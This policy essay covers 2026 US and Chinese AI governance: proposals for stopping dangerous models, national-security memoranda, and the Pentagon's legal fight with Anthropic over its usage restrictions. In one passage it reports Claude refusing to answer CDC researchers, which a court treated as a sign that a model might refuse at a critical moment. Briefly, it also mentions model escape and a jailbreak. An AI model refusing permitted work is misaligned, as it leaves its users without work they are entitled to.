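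Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it much harder for the government to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model might soon and foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. Requiring a judge's approval is a good protection against officials who hold a grudge, but officials who suspect a serious danger and can't prove it would have to wait. The government would probably have failed this test in June, when it acted against one of Anthropic's models.

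*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, borrows from the regulation of older dangerous technologies. Within six months, government scientists and security agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities and health officials classify laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks, and would have full access to models under development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to pass independent tests like those for weapons.

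Permanent examiners might have settled the argument about Amazon's jailbreak quickly, because they would already have known what the model could do. The hazard scale would be harder to apply to AI models than to nuclear facilities. Officials can classify a facility by the material inside it, but a model's abilities can change when someone finds a better way to prompt it. The proposal also doesn't name anyone with the power to stop a release, so a company that disagreed with its examiners could apparently release the model anyway and risk a penalty later.

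The June dispute is a useful test of the proposals that would change who can stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Probable effect on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | A review of 30 to 60 days before launch |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Perhaps none, since a new model has no earnings from the previous year |
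| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A hearing that the department would have struggled to win |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Nobody named | Federal examiners inside Anthropic before launch |

Of these, the compulsory review would do the most to prevent a repeat, if an approval also bound the government. Anthropic had let officials test Fable before launch, but that did not protect the company three days later. A formal approval could require the government to produce new evidence before reversing its decision.

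Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several incoming members want AI safety laws, and so do some Republicans. But a law that took discretion away from Trump would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. An override would require about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

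### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on October 16, covering 23 AI technologies, including certain models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The proposal would therefore still allow the kind of access that Lutnick's letter cut off.

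The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption protects the releases that have made Chinese models popular abroad. It also means the controls would do little to keep a published Chinese model from terrorists, although the ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

China published a draft of its list and invited comments before the controls took effect, whereas Anthropic did not get the same notice or chance to comment. But companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry issues a final version, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

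## Military and intelligence use, and the dispute with Anthropic

Governments also use frontier models to analyse intelligence, plan operations, and attack or defend computer networks. A government that thinks it needs AI for its security has to decide how quickly to adopt it, which uses to forbid, and how far to rely on the companies that own the models. American policy on all three questions changed between 2024 and 2026.

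### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, known as NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. Donald Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. Both presidents warned of rivals and wanted faster adoption of AI, but they attached different conditions to it.

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
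| Speed | Faster adoption, with minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses | The most advanced models "without delay" |
| Weapons | Military use within a "responsible human chain of command" | Commanders accountable for AI use, and new rules on autonomous weapons due in 90 days |
| Surveillance | Privacy and civil-liberties officials involved in oversight, and yearly inventories of high-impact uses | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
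| Suppliers | More competition, with safety and trustworthiness among the buying criteria | No company able to disable a system, or alter it without approval |

Neither president banned autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves much open to interpretation. Trump's deadline for revising it passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that chooses which people to kill could both qualify, though few people object to the first.

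The Pentagon is reorganising to use such weapons. Each armed service will set up its own component command in addition to the new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are less alarmed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change because both presidents made human commanders responsible. That principle survived, but Trump also rescinded the guidance that accompanied NSM-25. The guidance had required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, and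 had banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights.

### The civil-liberties critique

The privacy group EPIC objects mainly to the loss of those procedures. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that Trump's memorandum contains a promise to respect rights but little guidance for agencies on how to do so. EPIC also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens too.

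NSPM-11 partly addresses this criticism. It forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech and requires all use to comply with the Constitution, which protects noncitizens in the United States regardless of what the next clause says about citizens. It also directs officials to write a governance policy for AI in national-security systems within 90 days, so the rules were unfinished when EPIC criticised them four days after Trump signed the memorandum.

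The ban on "unlawful" surveillance is a weaker safeguard, because it forbids only what was already illegal. Its value depends on who decides what the law allows and whether anyone outside the agency can check. NSM-25 was also imperfect, since it let agencies waive the rules for high-impact uses, but it required them to keep a list of those uses and to involve officials whose job was to object.

### From contract talks to a ban

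American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how that relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon worked under those terms for about two years. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

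That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

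On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

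The formal designation is dated March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, which warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

One of Hegseth's threats implied that Anthropic was dangerous, and the other that it was indispensable. Lin took this apparent contradiction as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The two threats could also be consistent, because a government can fear a supplier when it depends on it, as a town might worry about its only power company. That fear would explain why officials wanted Anthropic's restrictions removed, but it would not explain forbidding a uniform manufacturer to use Claude for its payroll.

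### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the bans on March 26. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other designation while the country was at war. The court weighed the military's needs against "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

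On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, since Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

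Lin also found that the 2010 law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with a model before delivery. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

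On September 25 the Washington court upheld the second designation, 2–1, under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. The majority thought the law did not require a hostile motive, so it was enough that Claude might fail or refuse at a critical moment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malice.

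The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The first incident looks minor in Lin's account, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second may be the one Lin describes in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Neither incident suggests sabotage, but the refusals support the narrower worry that a model may not do what a soldier needs.

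The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, but the Washington court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, including the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Lin's ruling struck down the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

### The request for a rehearing

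On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national-security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before completing the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

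On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided by December 5. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but estimating the odds would also require knowing how many similar requests it turned down.

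### Who should set the terms

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

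As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their restrictions if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. A commander facing a missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Even so, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say in operations.

Michael has since described restrictions that go well beyond the two in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying on November 20 that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, which would be a serious problem for an arms manufacturer if true.

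Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows how its product fails, and that permission to use a tool does not make the tool fit for the job. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, the Pentagon had accepted them, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The argument about surveillance is different because the danger is that the model works well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst needs an hour to profile one person from data the government can legally buy. Profiling 260 million American adults would take 130,000 analysts a full year. If a model could do each profile for ten cents, the total would be $26 million. The law would be the same, but cost would no longer protect people's privacy. A contract limited only by "lawful use" would allow this until a court or Congress intervened.

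These two arguments conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, and perhaps to keep Claude out of contractors' weapons, but it does little to justify punishing a company for refusing the government's terms. Anthropic's argument is a good reason to refuse those terms, but it doesn't entitle the company to a contract.

NSPM-11 addresses only part of this disagreement. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that soldiers depend on, a sensible requirement that Claude already seems to have met. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year. But it does not require suppliers to allow every lawful use, a demand that comes from Hegseth's January order. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer,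 thinks Congress should write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. That would answer both the government's complaint about unelected executives and Anthropic's complaint about outdated law, although Congress might well allow uses that Anthropic would refuse.

### Limits on users and freedom for the state

In March the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk because it restricted soldiers too much. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, forced the company to withdraw two models because officials thought it restricted the public too little. Both actions follow from treating the state as what needs protection. Limits on foreigners and criminals then seem to protect the country, while limits on its own forces seem to endanger it. This reasoning works when the threat comes from outside the state, but it doesn't account for abuse by the state.

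A security framing alone does not determine policy. Biden also warned of losing ground to rivals, but NSM-25 listed inappropriate surveillance and careless use by American agencies among the risks to control. Within two years, the United States combined a security framing with quite different limits while facing the same main rival. The comparison is not a clean test, because the president changed and the models became far more capable.

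The dispute shows that officials can use powers meant for hostile suppliers against an American company, though courts disagree about whether this is legal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure of their legal position. It is hard to tell from one case whether this will become common. Howard and Lerman's *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (2026) reports that the government has also restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That case is much closer to what Congress intended.

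One dispute is also weak evidence about how other suppliers will behave. The former officials warned that companies will stop setting safety limits if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, but it might have accepted the same terms without seeing a rival punished. Researchers would need to compare contracts signed before and after March, and few are public. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which went public in November valued at almost $2 trillion, though Lin's orders had blocked the widest bans since March. A small company that earned half its income from the Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms.
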